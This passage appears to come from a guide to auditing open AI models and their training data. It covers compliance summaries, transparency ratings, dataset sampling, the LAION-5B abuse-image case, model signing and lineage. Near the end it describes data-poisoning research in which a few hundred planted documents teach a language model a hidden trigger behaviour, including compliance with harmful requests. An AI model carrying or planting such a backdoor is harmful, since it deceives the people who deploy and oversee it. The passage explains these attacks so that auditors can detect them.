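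The auditor then compares the document with the released files and with the developer's other documents. If the technical report gives 15 trillion tokens and the summary has a tick in the band below 10 trillion, one of them is wrong. If the data scripts download a dataset that supplies 8% of the public text, its name should be on the list of large datasets. Developers who operate in California also publish an account of their data under the state's AB 2013. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) explains that this account may name a dataset's source and collection period. The auditor can compare both with the EU summary. A contradiction is stronger evidence than agreement, because an employee may have copied the same mistake into every document.

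Claims of openness need this comparison too. Proton, which sells private email, advertised the code of its AI assistant Lumo as "fully open source". Dingemanse (2025), writing for the European Open Source AI Index, looked for that code and found only the code for the mobile and web apps. Proton had not published Lumo's hidden instructions or the method for choosing which of several models answers a question.

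Finally, the auditor lists the claims that no amount of reading can confirm, with the evidence that would test each one.

| Claim | What a reader can check | What would test it |
|---|---|---|
| The developer used no data from its users | Whether the answer fits the privacy policy | The full training data, or internal records of where it came from |
| The developer licensed all of its data | Whether other documents mention unlicensed sources | The licences, and a comparison with the full data |
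| The developer removed every site that had opted out | Whether the published filter code does what the text describes | A search of the training data for blocked sites |
| The developer trained the model on 14.8 trillion tokens | Whether other documents give the same number | Training records, or a repeat of part of the training |

### Grades for five summaries

Blankvoort and colleagues turned the EU template into 242 weighted questions. The date when the model went on the market has a weight of 1, the provider's name 5 and the list of crawled domains 25. A reader gives each answer 1 point if it is sufficient, 0.5 if partly sufficient and 0 if missing or inadequate, then multiplies the points by the weight. The score excludes questions that don't apply but includes optional ones, to reward developers who disclose more than they must. At two minutes a question, one reader would need about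 eight hours for all 242.

The questions fall into eight sections. Seven cover parts of the template, and the eighth covers the document itself, such as whether it is easy to find and has a date. Each question also measures one of six qualities. Clarity, completeness, consistency and correctness make up the transparency score, and accessibility and comprehension make up the usefulness score. According to the paper, a section's transparency score is the average of its scores for the four qualities, and the overall score is the average of the section scores.

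In January 2026 Blankvoort and colleagues found only four published summaries. They came from the Swiss team behind Apertus, the Polish volunteer project SpeakLeash (the Bielik model), the company Bria AI (Bria 3.2) and Hugging Face (SmolLM3). Blankvoort and colleagues also graded Microsoft's document on Phi-4, which resembles the template but does not carry its title. The "recalculated" columns in the table below are plain averages of the section scores in the paper.

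| Summary | Transparency, reported | Transparency, recalculated | Usefulness, reported | Usefulness, recalculated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus | 92.9% | 95.2% | 97.1% | 94.5% |
| Bielik v3 | 88.0% | 93.2% | 71.1% | 83.5% |
| Bria 3.2 | 87.0% | 92.5% | 94.7% | 92.3% |
| SmolLM3 | 82.5% | 86.3% | 86.0% | 69.8% |
| Phi-4 | 33.3% | 34.5% | 24.5% | 30.3% |

None of the overall scores follows from the stated rule. Apertus, for example, scored 100% for transparency in six sections, 87.04% for the document itself and 74.62% for general information. The average is (600 + 87.04 + 74.62) / 8, or 95.2%, not the reported 92.9%.

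The weights in the paper's appendix suggest why. For the document itself, Apertus earned 9 of 11 weighted points for clarity, 4 of 4 for completeness, 7 of 7 for consistency and 3.5 of 5 for correctness. Converting each score to a percentage and averaging the four gives 88.0%. Adding up the points gives 23.5 out of 27, or 87.04%, which is the figure in the paper, so Blankvoort and colleagues seem to have pooled the points. If they did the same for the overall score, general information, where Apertus did worst, would count for more than an eighth of it because it has many applicable questions.

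The choice of method doesn't change the order of the five on transparency, but it does on usefulness. SmolLM3 scores well above Bielik on usefulness in the paper and well below it in the recalculated column. Hugging Face got zero for usefulness on synthetic data, a section that contains few points but is one of only five that count towards SmolLM3's average. Both methods are reasonable, but anyone who cites the paper's scores should know that those scores don't follow the published rule.

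A high grade shows that a developer filled in the form well. Many of the 242 questions are about whether an answer is accurate, but Blankvoort and colleagues do not describe comparing the answers with training data or internal records. An outsider could hardly do so for Bria 3.2. Bria AI states that it trained the model only on licensed data, and in that case the template requires little more than a ticked box and the type of data. The model's documentation scored 100% in the section on private data.

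A false answer can even score higher than a missing one. If a developer ticks "no" for user data, the follow-up questions no longer apply and the section can score 100%, as it did for Apertus. A developer that falsely ticked "no" would get the same score. Microsoft left the section out and got 0%. Separately, in *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (2026), Blankvoort and colleagues wrote that the other four summaries "clearly meet the AI Act's bar". That claim is too strong, because the Commission also expects summaries to be accurate.

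It is also unclear how much the grades depend on the grader. One person scored each summary, then reviewed the scores with a second person. They recorded no disagreements, but two people working separately might not agree. An auditor who uses the 242 questions should have two readers score the document independently and compare their results before discussing them. Mozilla, which promotes open-source AI, funded the study and employs one of its authors.

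### Which large developers have published summaries

In January 2026 Blankvoort and colleagues found no summaries from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral, OpenAI or xAI. Most of these companies had published at least one by early August, when the Commission's enforcement powers began. On 7 August AI Accountability Lab counted 39 summaries, only one of them from a Chinese developer, MiniMax. By 2 December the Lab's public tracker, *GPAI Training Transparency*, listed 80, including new ones from ByteDance, DeepSeek and Tencent. The tracker gives no publication dates, so some summaries may have been online for a while before the Lab found them.

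The grades for one model from each of twelve large developers are below.

| Developer | Model | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA | Nemotron 3 and 3.5 | B | C+ |
| Amazon | Nova 2 Lite | C+ | C+ |
| Google | Gemma 4 | C+ | C |
| Microsoft | MAI Code 1.1 Flash | C+ | C |
| Tencent | Hy3 | C+ | C |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | C+ | D+ |
| Mistral | Mistral Large 3 | C | C |
| xAI | Grok 4.5 | C | C |
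| Anthropic | Claude Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 | C | D+ |
| Meta | Muse Spark | C | D+ |
| ByteDance | Seed 2.0 Pro | C | D+ |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-V4 | D+ | D+ |

Small developers of open models got the best grades, including the French company Pleias, with two A+ grades, and the Swiss team behind Apertus. However, Apertus 1.5 got a B+ for transparency, down from the first version's A. In August, the AI Accountability Lab wrote that no provider had named the websites it crawled, although the template requires a list.

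The tracker also lists 46 models that seem to need a summary but for which the Lab found none. They include OpenAI's open-weight model, GPT-OSS, and four releases of IBM's Granite. The list depends on the Lab's reading of the law. For example, OpenAI published a summary for GPT-5.6 Luna but not for GPT-5.6 Sol. That might be legal if Sol is a version of Luna with much the same training data. The list also has gaps. In August the Lab named Alibaba among the Chinese developers without a summary, but the December tracker includes none of Alibaba's models.

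### Rating whole companies

Wan and colleagues rate companies on 100 indicators covering the resources that went into a company's flagship model, the model itself and what happens after release. Examples include whether the company discloses its main data sources, the energy used in training or how many people use the model. For the 2025 edition, they asked 23 companies to report on their own practices, and seven did. They compiled the information themselves for six more, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, with the help of an AI agent, and checked its findings by hand.

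The thirteen companies averaged 40.69 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024. Part of the fall may be due to changes in the test, because Wan and colleagues rewrote the indicators and made several stricter. IBM scored 95, the highest score in the index's three editions. xAI and Midjourney tied for last with 14.

Developers that publish their models' weights can still score poorly on transparency. DeepSeek got 32 and Alibaba 26, according to the website of Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). The index gives points for information that isn't in the weights, such as where the training data came from, how much energy the training took and who uses the model. The five open-weight developers averaged about 50 and the eight closed developers about 35, but IBM and AI21 Labs account for that lead. The other three open-weight developers (Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta) averaged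 30.

Companies that wrote their own reports scored considerably higher, so a low score may partly reflect a company's unwillingness to take part. The most useful finding for auditors of open models may be that none of the thirteen companies adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests it reported.

The European Open Source AI Index instead rates individual model releases that their developers call open. Its August 2026 list, which appears to run from most to least open, starts with YuLan-Mini (from Renmin University's Gaoling School of Artificial Intelligence) and Apertus, and ends with Lumo. IBM's Granite is a few places below DeepSeek-R1, although Wan and colleagues scored IBM three times as high as DeepSeek. IBM discloses a great deal about how it works as a company, but that helps little if an auditor needs a file IBM hasn't released, such as the training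 data. Before relying on any of these ratings, an auditor should look up the individual indicator that bears on the claim being checked.

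## Auditing a training dataset

When a developer publishes its training data, an auditor can compare the documentation with the actual data. Most of the work is counting, sampling and searching. The main difficulty is size, because nobody can read trillions of words or look at billions of pictures. The auditor therefore relies on programs, which make mistakes, and on samples, which can miss rare content.

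### Fixing the version and rebuilding the data

Dataset makers add, remove and correct files after release, so the auditor starts by recording the version, the download date and a checksum for each file. This lets someone else repeat the audit on the same data.

Some image datasets contain links to images instead of the images themselves, so an auditor has to run a script that fetches each image from its original website. LAION-5B, from the non-profit organisation LAION, has more than 5.85 billion entries drawn from Common Crawl, each with a link and a caption. DataComp CommonPool, which a research team released in 2023, has 12.8 billion entries of the same kind.

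Some of the linked pictures will fail to download. For *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (2025), Hong, Hutson and colleagues downloaded part of CommonPool two years after its release and found that 21.4% of the links failed, although all of them had worked when the makers assembled the dataset. About a third of the failures were dead links, and in another 19% the websites refused permission. Some of the refused pictures opened normally in a browser, so the websites were probably blocking the download script.

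Some kinds of pictures are missing more often than others. Links with captions mentioning credit cards or social security numbers failed slightly more often than average, and links with captions mentioning résumés failed much less often. Because the captions are still available for missing pictures, an auditor can calculate a separate failure rate for each kind of content and report it beside the result.

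A link can also still work but lead to a different picture, since whoever takes over an expired web address can put anything there. In early 2023 LAION calculated a checksum for each original image to guard against this. Anyone who rebuilds the dataset can compare checksums and discard the pictures that have changed, although this also discards pictures with harmless changes, such as compression.

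A developer may publish scripts that rebuild the text training data from public sources, as the Apertus team did. The auditor runs them and compares the document and token counts with the developer's figures. If the technical report lists 15 trillion tokens and the rebuilt data has 14 trillion, the auditor needs to find the missing trillion before concluding what the data lacks.

### Counting and finding duplicates

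An auditor who has the dataset's files can count what they contain before searching for anything in particular. In *What's In My Big Data?*, Elazar, Bhagia and colleagues (2023) built a tool that does both and ran it on ten datasets used to train well-known models. The count function goes through the whole dataset and adds up documents, tokens, web domains or anything else a program can recognise. The search function uses an index of which words appear in which documents, so it can find a phrase without rereading the whole dataset.

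A dataset's size can make duplicates hard to find. C4, a dataset of web text, has 365 million documents, and comparing them all in memory would take more than 800 gigabytes. The tool instead calculates a 16-byte checksum from each document's text and compares the checksums. These take up about 6 gigabytes for C4, but comparing them finds only exact copies.

About half of the documents in the text dataset RedPajama were duplicates, as were about half of the English captions in LAION-5B. More than 60% of the documents in The Pile, another text dataset, were duplicates, mostly because its makers deliberately repeated some sources. An auditor should say whether a percentage refers to all documents or to distinct ones. Suppose 1,000 of a dataset's 10,000 documents are copies of one page with a phone number on it, and the other 9,000 are all different and contain no phone number. Then 10% of all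 documents contain a phone number, but only about 0.01% of distinct documents do.

Simple counts can also expose problems that nobody thought to look for. Elazar and colleagues sorted documents by length and found that the longest one in both The Pile and RedPajama was an entire encyclopedia of the social sciences, 28 million tokens long. The Pile also had 7,533 documents containing only blank space.

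Counting web domains is especially useful for checking a developer's claims, such as whether the domains named in an EU training-content summary are the largest. But the count requires web addresses, which only five of the ten datasets kept.

Elazar and colleagues used a machine with 224 processors and 882 gigabytes of memory, plus a group of servers for the search index. The ten datasets took up about 35 terabytes in total, a little more than half the estimated size of the Apertus training text. A university or a company could afford this, but most newspapers and campaign groups would have to rent the machines or use an index someone else has built.

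### Random samples and personal data

An auditor can count every instance of some content in a dataset if a program can recognise it reliably. If a person has to judge each item, the auditor needs a random sample, in which every entry has the same chance of selection. The share found in the sample is then an estimate of the share in the whole dataset, with a known margin of error.

Hong and colleagues audited CommonPool this way to find out what personal information it held. They used its smallest official version, a random selection of 12.8 million entries, or 0.1% of the total. To look for résumés, they ran software that reads text in pictures and searched the results for words such as "curriculum vitae". They then narrowed down the matches by hand:

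- 3,634 downloaded pictures contained one of the words.
- 805 of those showed a legible résumé or cover letter that was not obviously fake.
- 168 belonged to someone whom the team could find online, usually on LinkedIn, with at least three matching details such as a job title, a city or a graduation year.

The sample was a thousandth of the dataset, so the 168 résumés found in it scale up to an estimated 168,000 in the whole. The 95% confidence interval, which the team widened because they were making several estimates at once, is 136,000 to 200,000. Hong and colleagues report the lower end, "at least 136,000". That figure leaves out résumés that the word search missed and those of people with no public profile. Some of the résumés included the person's religion, disability, criminal record or children's dates of birth.

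The audit also tested CommonPool's face blurring. The dataset's makers had run a face detector on the pictures, and the download script blurs every detected face unless the user turns blurring off. Hong and colleagues ran a second detector, Amazon's Rekognition, on 100,000 random pictures. It found faces in 1,445 where the first detector had found none. The team checked all 1,445 and counted 854 with real human faces, 357 with drawings and 234 with no face. Scaled up to 12.8 billion entries, the 854 pictures give an estimate of 100 to 119 million with unblurred faces.

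Most of those faces were small and of low quality, so strangers might not recognise them. The central estimate of 109 million pictures with unblurred faces also includes links that no longer work. If all 100,000 pictures in the test came from working links, someone downloading the whole dataset in April 2025 would have received closer to 86 million such pictures. But the estimate leaves out every face that both detectors missed.

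Automatic tools for finding personal data miss some of it and also flag text that contains none. Microsoft's Presidio, which looks for names, addresses and identity numbers, flagged thousands of captions in the sample as containing government or financial identifiers. Many of these were random strings of digits, so Hong and colleagues counted only what they had confirmed by eye. They still found real passports, driving licences, and credit cards with their security codes. Their text analysis was mostly limited to English, and an auditor of a multilingual dataset would need separate tests for each language.

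To report both false positives and missed items, an auditor has to check some of the items that the tool did not flag. Suppose a tool flags 10,000 documents out of 10 million, and a check of 500 flagged documents shows that 60% contain personal data, which suggests about 6,000 correct detections. The auditor then reads 10,000 random unflagged documents and finds personal data in five. Scaled to all the unflagged documents, that is about 5,000 missed documents, with a 95% interval of roughly 1,600 to 11,700. The tool has probably found only a little more than half of the documents that contain personal data.

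Auditors also have to avoid spreading the information further. Hong and colleagues kept the pictures on a secure server, reworded the captions they printed, and added false details to their examples. They then searched the web for the altered text to make sure it did not lead back to the real person. Auditors may also have legal duties. The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, covers personal data even if it was already public, and applies to whoever handles it. Privacy laws in California and Oregon exempt much of what people have made public themselves.

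### Why sampling fails for rare content

Random sampling works for résumés and faces because CommonPool contains many of them. It fails for very rare content, even when a single example would be serious. In December 2023 the Stanford Internet Observatory reported 3,226 suspected images of child sexual abuse in LAION-5B, of which outside experts had confirmed 1,008, according to 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed After Discovery of Child Sexual Abuse*. With 3,226 such images among 5.85 billion entries, a random sample of one million would contain 0.55 of them on average and would have a 58% chance of containing none.

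If a share *p* of the entries has the content, the chance that a sample of *n* entries includes at least one example is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For a 95% chance, *n* must be about 3/*p*.

| Content | Share of entries | Expected in a sample of 1 million | Sample needed for a 95% chance of seeing one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pictures with faces that CommonPool's blurring missed | 1 in 117 | 8,540 | 350 |
| Résumés of people found online, in CommonPool | 1 in 76,000 | 13 | 228,000 |
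| Suspected abuse images in LAION-5B | 1 in 1.8 million | 0.55 | 5.4 million |
| Confirmed abuse images in LAION-5B | 1 in 5.8 million | 0.17 | 17.4 million |

Finding no rare content in a sample is weak evidence that the full dataset contains none. If an auditor checked a million random entries of LAION-5B and found no abuse images, the 95% upper confidence limit for the whole dataset would still be about 17,500 such images.

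### The search of LAION-5B

The Stanford investigators looked where abuse images were most likely to be. Thiel (2023), in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*, combined four methods; CSAM stands for child sexual abuse material. In an interview with Hendrix (2023), in *Exposing the Rotten Reality of AI Training Data*, Thiel described how the search went:

1. The team picked out entries with suspicious keywords or a high "unsafe" score, a number that LAION had attached to each picture to predict whether it was sexually explicit.
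2. It sent the links to PhotoDNA, a Microsoft service that compares pictures with known abuse images. PhotoDNA uses a perceptual fingerprint, which still matches if someone has resized or slightly altered the picture.
3. It passed the matches to the Canadian Centre for Child Protection (C3P), whose staff may legally view such material and could weed out false alarms.
4. It used the confirmed images to find hundreds of thousands of other entries that LAION's own data placed close to them in subject matter, and sent those to PhotoDNA too.
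5. It ran a program trained to recognise new abuse images on the pictures that PhotoDNA did not know, and sent the highest-scoring ones to C3P.
6. It compared the exact checksums in LAION's data with a list from the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children.

PhotoDNA accepted five links a second by default. At that rate, checking all 5.85 billion entries would take 37 years. A random sample of 5.4 million would take less than two weeks, but it would turn up only about three images.

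Users of the dataset had seen worrying captions and pictures for some time, and developers had flagged some of the images in online forums since April 2023, as Axios' *Child abuse images found in AI training data* (2023) reported, but nobody had measured the problem. The law also shaped the method. Thiel told Hendrix that people are not legally allowed to search for child abuse material and must report any they come across. According to Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse*, the researchers did not view the abuse images themselves and reported the matches to the American and Canadian centres. An auditor without such partners should not attempt this kind of search, because even downloading the pictures to check them can mean possessing illegal images.

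The result of a targeted search can't be scaled up to the whole dataset. The investigators chose entries that looked suspicious, so the share of abuse images among them can't be used to estimate the share in the rest. About 30% of the links they checked were already dead. If those links had led to abuse images as often as the live ones, the original number would have been about 1.4 times the number found. Thiel's guess was two to five times the number found, or roughly 6,500 to 16,000 images. Finding no abuse images in a random sample of a million entries would not have ruled out even the top of that range.

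### The 2024 reissue

LAION withdrew the dataset at once but could not recall the copies that others had made. The Observatory advised anyone who had built training sets from LAION-5B to delete them or clean them with the help of intermediaries (Fortune, 2023).

The original dataset was hard to clean because the hubs that host such datasets keep a record of every change. A corrected version would have come with a public list of the few thousand deleted links. Thiel told Hendrix that the team struggled to find a way to clean the data without giving people a "roadmap to the material itself".

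LAION (2024) released a corrected version, Re-LAION-5B, in August 2024. It had compared lists of fingerprints from C3P, the British Internet Watch Foundation and Thiel with checksums it had calculated in early 2023, which let it find matches without opening a link or viewing an image. The lists produced 1,129, 18 and 1,714 matches respectively, but the combined total was 2,236 because some links appeared on more than one list.

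LAION then removed these links together with about 65 million others that had a very high "unsafe" score and suspicious keywords. About one in every 29,000 deleted links was a known abuse link, so comparing the old and new versions doesn't show which links were illegal. Owners of old copies can therefore delete everything missing from the new version without learning which links those were. A stricter version leaves out about 176 million entries, including most sexually explicit pictures.

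LAION calls 2,236 a "strict upper bound" on the links to abuse images known to its partners, since many of the links were probably dead. The figure does not refute claims that the dataset contained many thousands, as LAION argues it does, because exact checksums miss images that are not on a list and copies altered by even one pixel. PhotoDNA can recognise altered copies. The figure is also lower than Thiel's 3,226 suspected images, some of which were on no list. An auditor could accurately say that Re-LAION-5B contains no links that matched LAION's partners' lists as of July 2024.

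The published total for Re-LAION-5B is 5.53 billion entries, about 320 million fewer than the original's 5.85 billion. Neither 65 million nor 176 million deletions would account for the whole difference. It may be harmless, but an auditor should ask the maker to explain it before treating the new version as the old one with known deletions.

LAION complained that it had heard about the Stanford report from journalists only a day before publication, whereas computer security researchers normally warn the affected organisation first. Thiel said the investigation began when an outsider reported problematic content and couldn't get anyone to act. Auditors who find illegal material should report it to the proper authority immediately and give the host time to remove it before publicity prompts people to look for it.

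Correcting the dataset did not change the models already trained on it. ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say* reported that Thiel praised the reissue but called for withdrawing "tainted models" that could still produce abuse images. Runway removed one of them, an old version of Stable Diffusion, that same week.

Publishing data for inspection can cause harm even when it contains no illegal images. Someone's old résumé may be hard to find on a forgotten website, but a searchable dataset puts it together with thousands of others. CommonPool includes the coordinates of every face its makers detected so that the script can blur them, but anyone can use the same coordinates to crop out the faces. Hosts can reduce the risk by asking users to apply for access, as LAION now does, though this makes independent audits slower.

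### Tracing licences and consent

An auditor who wants to know whether a developer was allowed to use a text has to trace it back to its source. This is difficult because people often combine datasets, repackage them and give the result a new licence. Mahari, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *The Data Provenance Initiative*, traced 1,858 datasets for fine-tuning language models, which they found in 44 popular collections. For each one, a person with legal guidance:

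- gathered every statement about its licence from the paper, the code repository and the hubs;
- looked for a licence that the authors had given to the data itself, since a licence for the accompanying code doesn't cover it;
- recorded whether it allows commercial use, requires credit to the authors, or requires others to share modified versions on the same terms;
- applied the strictest terms where there were several licences.

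The hubs had listed no licence for more than 70% of the datasets. Mahari and colleagues searched further and reduced that to 30%, so most of these datasets had a licence that the hub's page did not show. Of the Hugging Face licence labels they analysed, 66% were in a different use category from the one the dataset's creators had chosen, often a more permissive one. A company that relied on the label could have trained a commercial product on data released only for research.

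A correct licence label does not establish that everything in a dataset may be used, because people can license only what they own. Someone who collects 10,000 news articles and releases them under an open licence has not obtained the newspapers' permission. Mahari and colleagues recorded what dataset authors stated about their own licences, and point out that whether a licence is enforceable depends on the case. CommonPool's licence permits commercial use, but it covers the table of links and captions, not the pictures.

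An auditor who counted every copyright notice as a violation would also overstate the problem. Knowing Machines' *9 Ways To See A Dataset* found pictures in LAION whose captions claim a copyright that probably doesn't exist. The auction house Sotheby's, for example, claims copyright in a scan of a painting by Velázquez, who died in 1660. Courts have held that an exact scan of a public-domain work is not creative enough to earn its own copyright.

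Web pages often have no licence to check, and the best available sign of the owner's wishes is robots.txt, a file that sets out what crawlers may collect. Common Crawl obeys it, but CommonPool draws on crawls from 2014 to 2022, before many sites began to block AI developers. Hong and colleagues found that the download script respects a refusal attached to an individual image but ignores the site's robots.txt. An auditor therefore has to specify the date of the preferences a claim refers to, as the Apertus team did with January 2025.

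Consent from the people in the data is harder still to establish. A person who gave a newspaper a photograph for one article has not agreed to its use in training, and the caption doesn't record what they agreed to. People can ask to be removed from some datasets, but only if they know they are in them. When one person found their medical records in LAION-5B, a LAION developer replied that the website hosting the pictures was responsible.

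### Undisclosed synthetic data

Synthetic data, or text or pictures generated by an AI model, raises similar questions because some AI companies restrict how others may use their models' output. Mahari and colleagues cite the programming model WizardCoder. Its developers licensed it for commercial use, although they had trained it on output from OpenAI's models that was not for commercial use.

Developers can disclose the synthetic data they generated, but they may not know how much they collected from the web, as with the OpenAI answers in DeepSeek's crawled pages. Elazar and colleagues also found a lot of machine-generated text in web datasets. An auditor can search for phrases that chatbots often use, such as "as an AI language model", but this finds only carelessly copied text and also picks up articles about chatbots. It is best to report the number of documents containing those phrases,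 because nobody can reliably estimate the share of synthetic text from it.

### Why clean-looking data can still produce a harmful model

Even if an audit finds no illegal, toxic or private content in a dataset, a model trained on it could still behave badly, partly because models combine what they learn. Thiel's report, as quoted by 404 Media, notes that an image model can combine the concepts of children and sexual activity even if no training picture contained both. Removing every abuse image would not remove that ability. Thiel therefore suggested to Hendrix that dataset makers could leave out all explicit pictures, or all pictures of children.

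Filtering training text has had mixed results. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, review experiments in which removing documents on whole scientific fields, such as biology relevant to weapons, produced models that knew much less about those fields. But filtering out toxic text did little to preserve a model's good behaviour once someone altered the model. Researchers do not yet know whether dangerous abilities can emerge from documents that are each harmless on their own.

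An attacker can also plant documents that teach the model a hidden behaviour, often one that appears only after a particular trigger phrase. This is called data poisoning. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that an attack's success depends on the number of poisoned documents rather than their percentage of the data. Researchers had previously assumed that the attacker had to control a fixed percentage, which would make large models hard to poison.

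They trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the data. Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by the trigger and then random gibberish. With 250 documents, models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the trigger and otherwise wrote normally, even though the largest had trained on more than twenty times as much clean text as the smallest. With 100, the attack failed. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the 13-billion-parameter model's training tokens.

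An auditor is unlikely to come across so few documents by chance. If the auditor reads a random 0.1% of the dataset, the same fraction that Hong and colleagues took from CommonPool, there is a 78% chance that the sample contains none of the 250 poisoned documents. For a 95% chance of seeing one, the auditor would have to read about 1.2% of all documents, and would still have to recognise it as poisoned. Web data is full of broken text, so even gibberish may not stand out. A keyword search helps only if the auditor already knows the trigger.

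These experiments tested only simple hidden behaviours, in models much smaller than today's largest. Souly and colleagues also put the documents straight into the training data, so it is unclear how many would have got past a developer's filters. Further training on clean text slowly weakened the effect, at a rate that depended on how they had mixed in the poisoned data. But in a separate fine-tuning test, where the trigger made a model comply with harmful requests, the number of poisoned examples again mattered far more than their share of the data.

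Training data can seem harmless and still make a model misbehave, as *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues, 2026) and *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) both found.

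## Identifying a model and its ancestry

Before testing any weights, an auditor must identify which files to test, because one name can refer to many different models. DeepSeek, for example, gave similar names to R1 and six smaller related models. Someone who runs "R1" on a laptop almost certainly has one of the smaller models, and testing it provides no evidence about the full model.

Many people also get their copies from someone other than the developer. Longpre, Akiki and colleagues analysed 2.2 billion downloads of 851,000 Hugging Face models in *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025). Three groups that mostly repackage other developers' models accounted for more than 22% of downloads of new models in the year to August 2025. Repackaging often involves quantization, which stores each weight with fewer digits so the model fits on a smaller machine. Casper and colleagues list quantization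 among the changes that can make a model less safe, so an auditor can't assume a result for the original holds for the quantized copy.

### Hashes, versions and signatures

An uploader can replace the files on a model's page without changing its name. Hugging Face keeps a history of each page and gives every saved version its own identifier. The auditor should download a specific version (pinning) and put its identifier in the audit report. The auditor should also record a cryptographic hash of every file, a checksum that nobody knows how to reproduce with a different file. The small configuration and tokenizer files need hashes too, because changing them can change the model's behaviour.

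Two files with different hashes can contain the same weights, because saving weights in another format changes the hash. To check, the auditor has to load both files and compare the weights number by number.

Matching hashes show that two people have the same file, but not who made it. If a developer lists the hashes on the page that hosts the files, anyone who takes over the account can replace both. A digital signature solves this problem. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, describe a standard way to sign a whole model:

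1. The developer's software calculates a hash for every file and puts the hashes in a list.
2. It signs the list with a private key that only the developer holds, and saves the signature as a separate file.
3. The user's software recalculates the hashes, compares them with the list, and checks the signature with the matching public key.

NVIDIA signs each model version this way. The check fails if anyone has altered a signed file, even someone who broke into the hub (Hugging Face was breached in 2026). But the standard also accepts certificates that anyone can create for themselves, so an impostor can upload an altered copy of a well-known model with a valid signature under their own name. The free tool in Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* therefore has the user specify the expected signer. The auditor should get that identity from somewhere other than the download page.

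A valid signature shows that the holder of a particular key signed exactly these files. It is not evidence that the model is safe or that the signer trained it. Maruseac and colleagues plan to let developers include details such as the sources of training data, but a signature would not show that those details are true.

### Files that can run code

Opening a weights file can be dangerous for the auditor. PyTorch, a widely used programming library for AI, saves weights in the pickle format by default, according to Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning*. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding the data, and those instructions can run any program on the computer that loads the file. A malicious file could steal the auditor's passwords or tamper with the test results.

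Hugging Face scans pickle files and puts a warning tag beside those that look unsafe (Trail of Bits, *Fickling's new AI/ML pickle file scanner*, 2025). Some scanners check for functions on a forbidden list, so attackers can evade them by using functions that aren't on it. PyTorch has a safer loader that permits only a few operations, but *SafePickle* (2026), citing an earlier study, reports that this loader rejects 15% of files on Hugging Face.

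The safetensors format avoids the problem because it stores only the weights and a description of their layout, though the model itself can still be poisoned. Checkmarx's *Free Hugs What to Be Wary of in Hugging Face Part 4* recommends safetensors but warns users to review any code that comes with the model, since some models need their own programs to run. Hugging Face's *Third-party scanner* points out that pickle is not the only risky format, since models made with the Keras programming library can contain layers that run arbitrary code. The safest course is to open an unfamiliar model on an isolated machine that holds no passwords.

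### How hubs record parentage

Once the auditor has the right files, they need to find out which earlier models the files came from. Hugging Face displays a family tree for many models, but the tree relies on what uploaders report. Hugging Face's *Model Cards* explains that the uploader can name one or more parents in a field called "base_model". The hub then infers whether the new model is a fine-tuned version, a compressed copy, a merge or an adapter (a small set of extra weights that modifies the parent). If the uploader leaves the field blank, the tree won't link the model to its parents, and Hugging Face does not require a model card at all. Its staff sometimes ask developers to add the missing information, as davanstrien did for one model in *Add base model metadata*.

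In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) used uploaders' records of parent models to trace family trees among 1.86 million models. A typical tree starts with a company's release and continues with volunteers' versions. IBM's Granite 3.1, for example, had 146 recorded descendants over five generations, and some families went back nearly 40 generations. The trees include only the links that uploaders recorded, so a model with no recorded parent may be original or have an undeclared one.

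Longpre and colleagues also found the hub's records inadequate and paid trained annotators to work out what each model came from. They could afford this for only 2,875 models, 0.3% of the total, but these accounted for about half of all downloads.

### What derivatives lose

A model's licence often differs from its parent's. Laufer and colleagues compared licences across 320,065 recorded links between parent and child models and found a change in about 48,000 (15%), often to a more permissive licence. A change isn't always a violation, because some licences allow derivatives to be released on other terms. But the licence for Google's Gemma models requires anyone who shares a derivative to pass on the same agreement, which restricts some uses. When a Gemma derivative had a different licence, it was most often Apache 2.0 or MIT, which have no such restrictions. As with datasets, the label alone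 is unreliable, so an auditor should read the licence of every ancestor back to the original model.

Documentation also shrinks from parent to derivative, with the parent's model card about twice as long on average. About 30% of derivatives had cards containing a phrase such as "automatically generated". A short card may be enough if it links to a thorough one for the parent. However, the derivative's makers may have changed the behaviour that the parent's card describes, and an automatically generated card is unlikely to mention that.

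Longpre and colleagues found a similar decline in what people download. Among the models they checked by hand, those with no documented licence accounted for 17.3% of downloads up to 2022 and 31.2% in 2025. The share of downloads going to models with public training data fell from 79.3% to 39.8%. The share for which the whole chain's data is public must be lower still, because for a derivative model they counted only the data that its makers had added. A fine-tuned version of Meta's Llama could count as transparent although Meta has not published Llama's training data.

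### A statistical test of independence

If the records are missing or disputed, an auditor can look for ancestry in the weights. In *Independence Tests for Language Models*, Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) developed a test based on the order of a model's hidden units, the small calculations inside each layer. Each layer has thousands of these units, and their order is arbitrary because anyone can shuffle them along with their connections without changing the model's outputs. Training starts from random weights, so the fifth unit in one model has no special resemblance to the fifth unit in a model trained separately. Fine-tuning adjusts the units but leaves them in the same positions.

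For two models with the same architecture, the test works like this:

1. Null hypothesis: assume that the two models started from independently drawn random weights.
2. Matching: in each layer, compare every unit of one model with every unit of the other, and pair them off so that the total similarity is as high as possible.
3. Test statistic: calculate the rank correlation between each unit's position and its partner's position. It is 1 if every unit pairs with the one in the same position, and close to 0 if the pairing is random.
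4. P-value: calculate the probability of a correlation at least this high if the null hypothesis is true.
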